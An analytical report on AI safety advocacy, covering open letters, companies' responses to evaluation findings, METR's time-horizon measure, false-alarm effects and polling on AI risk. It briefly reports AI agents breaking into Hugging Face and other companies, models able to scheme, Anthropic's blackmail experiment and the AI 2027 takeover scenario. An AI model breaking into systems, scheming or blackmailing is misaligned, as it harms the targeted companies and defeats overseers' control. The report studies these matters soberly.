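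The interviews are limited evidence. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and they acknowledge the bias in their sample. Most of the conversations took place a month or more after the letter came out, when critics had attacked it as alarmist and unrealistic, so some signatories may have played down their original agreement. Even so, a signatory who disagreed with almost every line can't have signed because they agreed with the text as a whole.

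### A short text or a usable demand

The extinction statement avoided most of these disagreements because it proposed no specific policy. Its single sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who wanted an international treaty could sign it, and so could a chief executive who wanted to keep building AI. For the same reason, an official could agree with it fully and still have no particular action to take.

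The pause letter was much more specific. It told developers what to stop and for how long, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not act. But its specificity gave people more to reject, and the demand still had gaps. The institute had not said how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and a pause made commercial sense to each company only if its rivals paused too. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not trust one another enough to pause together.

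The superintelligence statement shows that a short text can contain a demand. In 30 words, it called for a prohibition and set two conditions for lifting it. A legislator would still have had to decide which training runs to prohibit, who speaks for the scientific community, and how to measure public support. A wide coalition is likely to split over these details.

The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* would probably split even sooner. They include Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, admitted that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They agreed that Anthropic should not amass power in the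 name of safety, but Elmore and Verdon would probably give opposite answers to a senator who asked them for a suitable law.

The Center's announcement contained more that an official could check. The Center pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February, and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An organiser can open with a sentence that many people will sign and put the evidence and proposals in a separate document, so that signatories don't have to endorse every detail.

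### A letter from inside the companies

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory methods for slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A government could meet their request by funding this work, without first deciding whether a slowdown was necessary, which also made the letter easier to sign. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

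The letter came out one week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. That is little time to agree on a text and collect so many names, so the organisers may have started preparing before the disclosure, as successful advocates do in Kingdon's account.

On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, endorsed the letter by name in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). This is clear official support, but it does not amount to acting on the letter. Gottheimer also began with the break-ins, so the letter may have mattered less to him than those earlier events.

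According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the break-in had already forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause letter had not achieved this, but the break-in gave OpenAI an immediate reason to stop, whatever its competitors did.

### Public attention after the 2023 letters

Trippenbach and colleagues used internet search data to judge whether the 2023 letters had interested the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that three years of prominent warnings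 did not mobilise the public.

However, search data can understate interest. Google Trends, a common source of such figures, sets the busiest moment in a chart at 100 and scales everything else to it. If people made 2,000 searches a day in June 2023 and 100,000 at a peak in August 2025, the first figure would appear as 2, even if it was ten times the usual level. People who had just read about the letters may have searched for "AI pause" or "Elon Musk letter" instead. Neither problem would explain a lack of protests or petitions, which is closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues care about.

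Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seems to have drawn more public attention than the 2023 letters, judging by the surge that *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. The resignation was a stronger signal of sincerity than a signature because Coxon gave up a job, and most people who sign a letter give up nothing. But the comparison isn't fair, because by September 2026 AI agents had attacked real companies and the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, which drew further attention.

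### Whether the letters changed officials' minds

Officials may have responded to the letters even if the public did not. Axios argued in September 2023 that the pause letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. After the letter came out, the White House obtained safety commitments from AI companies, and Britain arranged a summit. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, called the commitments inadequate but hoped the summit could help slow AI development.

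On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded publicly to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared its main concern. They asked the US president and the president of the European Commission to call a summit, and promised rules for the large general-purpose models the letter was about. The Parliament included such rules in the position it adopted in June.

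After the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that the government was looking "very carefully" at the issue. Eight days after the statement, Britain announced it would host the summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI similar to the IPCC. In the same speech she offered AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers, so she evidently did not take the statement as a reason to slow AI down.

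These examples support the idea that the letters made the concern respectable. Von der Leyen could raise human extinction in a major speech by quoting a sentence that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed. García Martínez was still using the same signatures to open meetings with British lawmakers two years later, long after the news coverage had ended.

The evidence that the letters changed decisions is much weaker. The EU's governments had agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI in December 2022, before either letter. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street reported that they had discussed "existential threats", so the extinction statement can't have introduced Sunak to the idea. ChatGPT's success could have prompted both the letters and the government action.

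The letters may have failed to mobilise the public and still made it easier for officials to talk about extinction. A better test would use parliamentary records from the months before and after each letter. If the letters made the subject respectable, politicians who had never mentioned extinction should have started to do so soon afterwards, and some should have cited the signatories. If ChatGPT was the main cause, mentions should already have been rising, with no extra jump when the letters appeared.

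The organisers may also have lost support among developers by gaining respectability among officials. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the people behind the pause letter of "virtue signaling" and said that it "hurts the cause", because they needed credibility with developers.

### A statement on the eve of a share sale

The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) mentions the offering in its first sentence. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, the first day of trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center in *AISN #86* (2026), reported that the count had passed 1,000 by 24 November.

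Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day up 17%, at about $97 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company was then worth about $1.76 trillion (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). The share price cannot show whether investors ignored the statement.

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's price just before and just after it. Anthropic's shares had no market price before 19 November, so the only comparison is with the offer price, which the company and its banks had set. New shares usually rise above that price on the first day. The effect of the statement would be:

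effect = actual first-day rise − rise without the statement

Nobody knows how much Anthropic's shares would have risen without the statement. CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading* and Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) describe two other large share sales from 2026. The statement reduced the rise by 2 percentage points if Anthropic would otherwise have matched SpaceX, and by 51 if it would have matched Cerebras. Neither company is similar enough to Anthropic to settle the question.

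Later prices don't show whether the statement had an effect. Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, but many things besides the statement could have lowered it by then. Someone who wanted to find an effect could also pick whichever date supported one.

Investors had also already read much of the warning in Anthropic's own prospectus, which said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The statement could even have pushed the share price up. The Center complained that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and an investor who cared only about profit might have welcomed confirmation that the company was racing to build it first.

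The signatories complained about safety, so Anthropic's decisions would be a better measure of success than its share price. The company's public response to critics did not indicate any change. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety at the center of the systems it builds.

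## Whether AI companies act on published findings

A safety finding about a particular model is easier to follow up than an open letter, because a researcher can check whether the developer fixed the problem. In a November 2026 study of outside evaluations, the Belfer Center team checked this and found no adequate public response from the developer to 86% of the serious problems in those evaluations.

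### What the Belfer Center counted

Casper, Singh and colleagues identified 1,120 distinct findings in the 449 reports. They kept the 211 that came from actual tests, were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible hazard under the safety policies that AI developers had published. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

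A mitigation counted as a response only if it was proportionate to the risk, specific, public and credited to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot encourages users' delusions in long conversations. A blog post promising "continued investment in safety" would not count, because it describes no specific change. A new limit on conversation length would not count either if the company never mentioned the evaluator.

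| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 18.8% of all findings |
| Significant risks | 179 | 84.8% of adverse findings |
| Significant risks with an adequate public response | 25 | 14.0% of significant risks |
| Significant risks without one | 154 | 86.0% of significant risks |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19.0% of adverse findings |
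| Adverse findings followed by binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

These headline figures show how often companies responded in public, but not whether publicity or good timing made a response more likely, because they do not separate findings by whether they made the news or whether they were released before or after a launch. Even a comparison of well-known and obscure findings would have to allow for how serious each flaw was.

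### Fixes that nobody announces

An engineer can read a report on Monday and change a filter by Friday without anyone outside the company knowing. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such changes. Announcing a fix admits that there was a flaw, and the announcement could help an attacker or a lawyer who is suing the company. If s is the share of the 154 unanswered findings that companies acted on without saying so, then:

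share acted on = (25 + s × 154) / 179

Companies acted on 14% of the significant risks if s is zero, 35% if it is a quarter, and 57% if it is a half. Nobody outside the companies knows s, so the study is compatible with companies ignoring most of these findings or acting on most of them. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify.

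The study is therefore a better measure of public accountability than of the total effect of evaluations. Accountability still matters because if a company fixes a flaw silently, its customers can't tell whether they are still exposed, the evaluator doesn't know there is a fix to test, and other developers with the same flaw don't learn from it.

Companies may also have had too little time to act on some of the 154 findings. A company had at most three and a half months to respond to a report from August 2026 before the study came out. In other cases the developer may have replaced the model or had good grounds to reject the result. The findings are not fully independent either. If one report contains five findings and the company ignores the report, that decision counts five times.

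Companies could also appear more responsive than they are. A company might credit an outside evaluator for a change it had already planned, or announce a patch that stops working a week later. A documented fix counts as a response even if no one tested it.

The team compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American transport already has a duty to respond. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and must give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule would not force AI developers to fix anything, but it would put their refusals on record. Researchers could then tell whether a company disagreed with a finding or never read it.

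### What governments did with the findings

Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. The higher rate does not mean that governments were more responsive than companies, whose rate was 14%, because the two rates cover different sets of findings and an official can take up a finding without changing anything about the model.

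Only one case was binding, partly because few officials had the power to bind anyone. California's law on advanced AI and the European Commission's main enforcement powers both took effect only in 2026, near the end of the study period. For most of the period, an official convinced by an evaluation could quote it in a speech or a consultation but could not order a developer to act on it. Now that both are in force, the number of binding actions could rise even if evaluations don't improve or get more publicity.

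### How findings reach the engineers

Contacting a company directly is often a faster way to reach the people who can change a model than publishing a report. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's ChatGPT Agent product by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two new security flaws and reported them to OpenAI immediately. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

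Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the institute tested it again. OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product fixes, and others led to changes in how OpenAI trained its filters or enforced its rules. By OpenAI's account, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger at the end.

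The same two institutes tested early versions of the filters that stop Anthropic's models from answering harmful requests. One attack prompted the company to redesign the safeguard instead of patching a single weakness, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

These changes count as uptake, and they did not depend on press coverage. The testers had unreleased versions, internal documents and regular contact with the engineers who could make the changes. A company that works this closely with testers is almost certain to notice their findings, and its engineers can ask about anything they don't understand or believe. METR, a nonprofit, has some of the same advantages through its employee-like access at Anthropic.

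But both accounts come from the companies, and neither reports how many findings the company left unfixed, so they give no success rate to compare with the Belfer Center's 14%. The Belfer sample consists of published reports, so it may also miss findings that a government institute reports only in private. If evaluators publish mainly the problems that private talks failed to solve, the sample will make companies look less responsive than they are.

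Private testing could also make the British institute, UK AISI, reluctant to criticise developers in public, because it works closely with them and needs their cooperation.

Companies also pay outsiders to test their models. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for these assessors. They can check the company's own work, for example by rerunning a test in which a model scored just below a danger threshold. They can attack the model with methods of their own choosing. They can also supply expertise that the company lacks, such as in biology. The attacks seem the most likely to reveal something the company did not expect. The developer chooses when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look.

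Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the companies themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell who tested a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it had commissioned external safety tests but did not name the evaluators. One option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is to announce a review's dates and purpose and give the company's staff the full results, without publishing any findings. Even if engineers acted on every finding, a study like the Belfer Center's would not record it.

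*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) argues that many researchers without a contract do not report the flaws they find, because they lack legal protection and a suitable channel. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company concerned.

Engineers can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on each new version of a model to see whether a change helped. A written report goes out of date faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers can reuse the code from Anthropic's blackmail experiment as they would a benchmark, though they can also train a model to pass the test.

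### What gets a paper read

Many findings still reach technical staff as ordinary papers, competing with everything else their colleagues publish. Researchers in physics, computer science and related fields usually post papers on the website arXiv before journal review, and arXiv announces new papers in a daily list. The order of the list once depended on submission time, so Haque and Ginsparg (2009) could test whether a paper's position in one day's list affected its citations for years afterwards.

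Astrophysics papers listed first had a median number of citations 83% higher than other papers. Some authors had timed their submissions to get that position, and those authors may also write better papers or promote them more. Among papers that seemed to have been listed first by accident, the advantage was 44%.

*Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) studied two large communities in theoretical high-energy physics. It found that papers at the end of the list also gained readers and citations, almost as much as those near the top. Readers may start at either end and skim the middle.

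A further result makes the accidental positions look less random. In one of the two communities, papers in last place had even more citations if they were submitted shortly before the deadline. A few minutes' difference in submission time should not make a paper more useful, so authors who submit close to the deadline may differ from the rest in some way that also affects citations. The same could be true of authors who submit at other times of day, so part of the 44% might come from the authors and not from the position.

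For AI papers, a post by a well-known account may matter more than a place in the list. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg et al., 2024) compared each of more than 8,000 papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts with a similar unshared paper, matched by year, publication venue and topic. The median citation count was two to three times as high for the shared papers.

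This is far more than the 7% or 12% gain that Branch and colleagues found in their randomised trial, and that gain could be due to chance. Much of the difference is probably due to selection. The people who run the AI accounts read many papers and choose those they think are important, and two papers on the same topic at the same conference can differ greatly in quality.

The effect of a post could also be larger in AI than in ecology. The AI accounts have hundreds of thousands of followers, many of them in the field, whereas the ecologists' tweets averaged 3,000 views. AI research also moves faster, so if people overlook a paper in its first week, a newer one may have replaced it by the time they would have found it. One of the popular accounts could test this by listing twice as many papers as it has room for and flipping a coin to decide whether to post each one.

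None of these studies measured whether a company changed a model. Academics cite papers for many reasons, and an engineer who uses a finding to fix a product may never cite the paper. At most, the results suggest that a safety researcher gains something from being visible on the day a paper comes out, and that this takes little effort.

### A measure that spread

METR's time horizon has spread much further than most results in AI safety. In March 2025 METR published a way of measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete. Its researchers timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a few seconds to many hours, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated it by fitting a curve of this form:

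P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 0.86, a model would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Over the six years between them, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. METR has since added new models as they came out.

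Companies and governments quickly adopted the measure. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included METR's estimate of a little over two hours. Britain's AI Security Institute used the same approach for hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that the length of the tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The second *International AI Safety Report* also used METR's results.

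Expressing the result in minutes of work probably helped more than reducing it to a single number. Most people know roughly what an hour of work is, but a score of 62% on a coding benchmark means little to someone who has not seen the questions. The single number did help, because an official can repeat "about 50 minutes" without understanding the test. But nearly every AI benchmark produces a single number, and most of them never reach a minister.

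Repetition also seems to have mattered. Each important new model adds a point to METR's time horizon chart, which gives people a reason to return to it. By contrast, METR reported in July 2025 that experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The press covered this result widely, but it described the tools of early 2025, and readers had no simple way to update it as the tools improved. The time horizon also has no upper limit, whereas a benchmark scored out of 100 stops being useful once models approach full marks.

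The chart also makes it easy to compare models with each other and with a forecast. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow eightfold in 21 months, and anyone can check later whether it did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, used the trend in its forecasts.

One case cannot show which of these features mattered most, because METR introduced them all together. The measure also appeared just as companies started selling agents for long tasks, so interest might have been high whatever form the measure took.

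The number's simplicity helped it spread but also makes it easy to misread. A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours, within a particular set of tasks that are mostly tidier than ordinary work. It does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job or work alone for two hours. In the original study, the horizon for 80% reliability was about a fifth as long, and a company deciding whether to trust an agent would care more about that figure.

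A measure can also be widely used without anyone acting on what it shows. Governments and companies have changed what they test and report, which is a modest form of uptake, but it is much harder to find a model that a developer delayed or restricted because its time horizon was too long. Companies also have a commercial reason to publicise this result, since customers may see a longer time horizon as a sign that the product can do more. They have no such reason to publicise the 179 significant risks in the Belfer study, so a group that reported safety flaws in an equally clear and regular series might not be received as well.

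## How warnings gain and lose credibility

Developers have a commercial interest in showing what their models can do, which makes people suspicious when the same companies warn about those models. Officials and voters have usually heard earlier warnings, and they judge a new one partly by who issued the others and how those turned out. A warning that gets attention today can therefore make people less willing to believe the next one.

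### Warnings as marketing

A company that warns that its model could help someone attack a power grid is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers benefit from this. If testers find that a model can scheme and plan, the result supports OpenAI's claim to be on track to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). Developers can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. The more that alarming results look like company publicity, Leicht writes, the less politicians will trust evaluations as a basis for rules.

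Critics made a similar charge when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and some of the British parliamentarians who met ControlAI made it again. Evaluators can attract suspicion too. Some funders of evaluations also fund policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht thinks this conflict of interest reduced support for the bill, even though Hendrycks later resolved it.

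The companies answer that the dangers are real and that silence would be worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that people could already verify some of the behaviour the company reported. He compared a company that kept quiet to the cigarette and opioid makers that knew their products were dangerous and did not disclose it.

A warning can be both true and good for business, so a company's motive doesn't settle whether the danger exists. It affects how much the warning adds to what people already know. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere warnings from advertising:

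- **Unflattering results.** A company that wanted only publicity would report that its model is dangerously clever and leave out that it is unreliable or easy to misuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 did disclose that early versions obeyed harmful instructions.
- **Costs.** A company that believes its own warnings should sometimes give up money or speed. OpenAI's pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face is an example, although the attack had put the company under pressure to act.
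- **Outside confirmation.** People with no stake in the company should reach similar conclusions when they see the same evidence. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report make this harder to check.

Anthropic's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks" is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies that sell shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so they have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of.

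### What weather forecasters know about false alarms

Forecasters have worried for decades that people will ignore tornado warnings after too many false ones. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows in the area they cover. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. After allowing for other differences between areas, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths.

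Survey results differ from Simmons and Sutter's. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the records for their counties. Most thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter. The survey asked about behaviour directly, whereas Simmons and Sutter could not observe why people died, but its self-reports are less reliable than their data on deaths.

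*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed advice less often when it had produced many more false alarms, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants were more willing to follow the advice and made better decisions.

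A short calculation shows why a stated probability can protect a forecaster's reputation. If a listener starts with trust t in a forecaster, then after n warnings with no disaster:

new trust = t × (1 − p)ⁿ / (t × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − t) × (1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. If the forecaster is reliable, the chance of disaster after a warning is whatever the forecaster says it is, and otherwise it is 1%. After three warnings come to nothing, trust in the forecaster falls to 11% if the forecaster put the chance of disaster at 50% each time. It falls only to 43% if the forecaster put the chance at 10%, because even a reliable forecaster would then see nothing happen most of the time.

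Stating a warning's probability protects the speaker's credibility only if listeners hear it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that policy groups usually hedge carefully, but that busy meetings and news coverage drop the hedges and leave the dire scenario. His example is the warning that AI would help people create dangerous pathogens. Advocates used it to make the risk tangible, and some decision-makers thought the danger was more urgent than it was. When later studies suggested that existing models gave limited help, the advocates lost credibility.

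Leicht published this in December 2024. Five months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, largely because of concerns about nuclear and biological weapons. The pathogen warning may have been early rather than false, but for a while nobody can tell an early warning from a false one. Tornado forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, while a warning that AI could escape human control may have no deadline. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for such warnings, so people judge them by impression.

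### Did the public stop worrying?

If repeated warnings wear people out, worry about losing control of AI should have fallen since 2023. In one set of figures attributed to the Seismic Foundation, the share of people worried fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, wrote in November 2025 that the share was steady at around 60%.

The foundation's own survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One survey cannot measure a change over two years, so the reported fall must also rely on an earlier poll, whose wording and sample may have differed. The 60% figure has a similar weakness, because Trippenbach and colleagues took it from several polls.

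A better test is to follow one question over time. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It reported "very" and "somewhat" concerned answers together. YouGov repeated the question with smaller samples, including 1,989 adults that November and 1,110 in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It also asked the question twice in 2025.

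| Question to American adults | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| Same question | November 2023 | 43% |
| Same question | November to December 2024 | 36% |
| Same question | March 2025 | 37% |
| Same question | June 2025 | 43% |
| Concerned about loss of human oversight of AI | July to August 2025 | 85% |
| Expect AI to have consequences beyond our control | August 2025 | 67% |
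| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 to 2026 | 50% to 52% |

Concern about extinction fell by seven points between November 2023 and late 2024, more than the roughly four points that chance could easily produce, then recovered by June 2025. It neither halved nor held steady at 60%. Fatigue with warnings alone would be a poor explanation for the recovery, since the warnings continued. Interest in ChatGPT may have faded and then returned as people used AI more, but the polls cannot show the cause.

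The other rows show how much the wording matters. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 85% of respondents were concerned, almost twice YouGov's figure for extinction that summer. Losing oversight is a milder prospect than extinction, and the answer options also encouraged concern. People could say they were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, or unfamiliar with the topic, so "somewhat" was the mildest level of concern they could choose. Only 58% were extremely or very concerned. The 67% comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, reported by Futurism, and measures what people expect rather than how much it worries them.

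YouGov's question is ambiguous as well. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but is very unlikely could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not at all concerned".

General unease about AI has been more stable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 Americans in early 2025 and found that worry about AI had risen since 2023. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether a real incident changed people's minds.

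### Putting a date on the danger

A date makes a slow danger easier to report. In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. The *Guardian* reported in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and the number spread to speeches and protest signs. *Now or Never* (Boykoff and Pearman, 2019) traces how media coverage of the report helped to create this deadline for action.

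The IPCC had described 2030 as a point on a path, not a date when disaster would suddenly begin. Warming of 1.6°C does less damage than 1.8°C, so cutting emissions remains worthwhile after a missed target. In 2019 Myles Allen, who co-wrote the report, publicly asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. When the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years without action, opponents of climate policy repeated the line to ridicule her. She later explained that she had not meant it literally.

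In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama and colleagues called on the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. When a deadline passes, some people may conclude that the scientists were wrong because the world is still here, and others that it is too late to act. The climate deadline probably helped draw attention and recruit protesters, but nobody has measured whether this gain outweighs the later loss of trust.

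The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put a year in the title of *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

The forecasters had never been sure of the year. They chose 2027 because it was roughly their most likely single year, but their middle estimates were later. The two can differ a lot, as an invented forecast shows:

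| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 33% |

The most likely year in this forecast is 2027, but the forecast also gives a 70% chance that the event comes later, and its middle estimate is 2029. A reader who sees only "2027" in a title cannot know this.

In late 2025 the group moved its estimates later, to around 2030 in Kokotajlo's case. Forecasters should revise their estimates on new evidence, but in January 2026 the *Guardian* reported the change as a delay to the possible destruction of humanity. Readers who remembered only the title *AI 2027* could mistake an ordinary revision for an admission of error. It is too early to say the scenario was wrong, because 2027 has not yet begun.

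A forecaster who avoids dates cannot miss one, but can never show that a warning was right. *AI 2027* included detailed predictions for the years before its most dramatic events, which readers can check one by one. A range of years in the title would have attracted less attention. A group could instead keep a memorable date, publish the probabilities beside it, and announce in advance when it will update them, so that a revision looks routine.

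### How AI becomes a party issue

A warning can also lose half its audience if people come to associate it with one party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the early stages of this process in American states. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021 and received 129 responses from 44 states. They also followed four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

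Democratic and Republican legislators agreed more on the problem than on how to address it. Overall, 65% of the legislators preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no clear difference between parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more likely to think the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits (51% compared with 18%).

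Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the margin of error on their figures is roughly 15 percentage points. The larger gaps between the parties are unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey could easily miss a smaller one. The response rate was about 2%, so the sample may also overrepresent legislators who already cared about AI.

The laws show how a bill's wording and requirements could bring the parties together or divide them.

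| State and year | What the law covered | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Telling job applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, and getting consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reporting applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
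| Colorado, 2021 | Testing insurers' use of AI for unfair discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. When opponents disputed that the tools were biased, its Republican sponsor emphasised instead that nobody could see how they weighed each factor. Legislators removed that requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. Its strongest outside supporter was the trade association for bail insurers, whose members stood to lose business if courts used the tools to release more people before trial.

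At Colorado's 2021 hearings on its insurance bill, insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics testified on facial recognition, all in favour of restrictions, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law supported the facial recognition law. The academics may have helped, but the two bills covered different industries, and the users of facial recognition disagreed among themselves.

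Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak measures can hide disagreement about strong ones. Republicans may accept a notice to job applicants to avoid stricter rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards them. All four cases ended in a new law, so they do not show how often partisanship stopped a bill from passing. None concerned losing control of AI.

Among the public, Democrats and Republicans are fairly close in their concern about the most severe risks. In a YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not name AI. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that an American study found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

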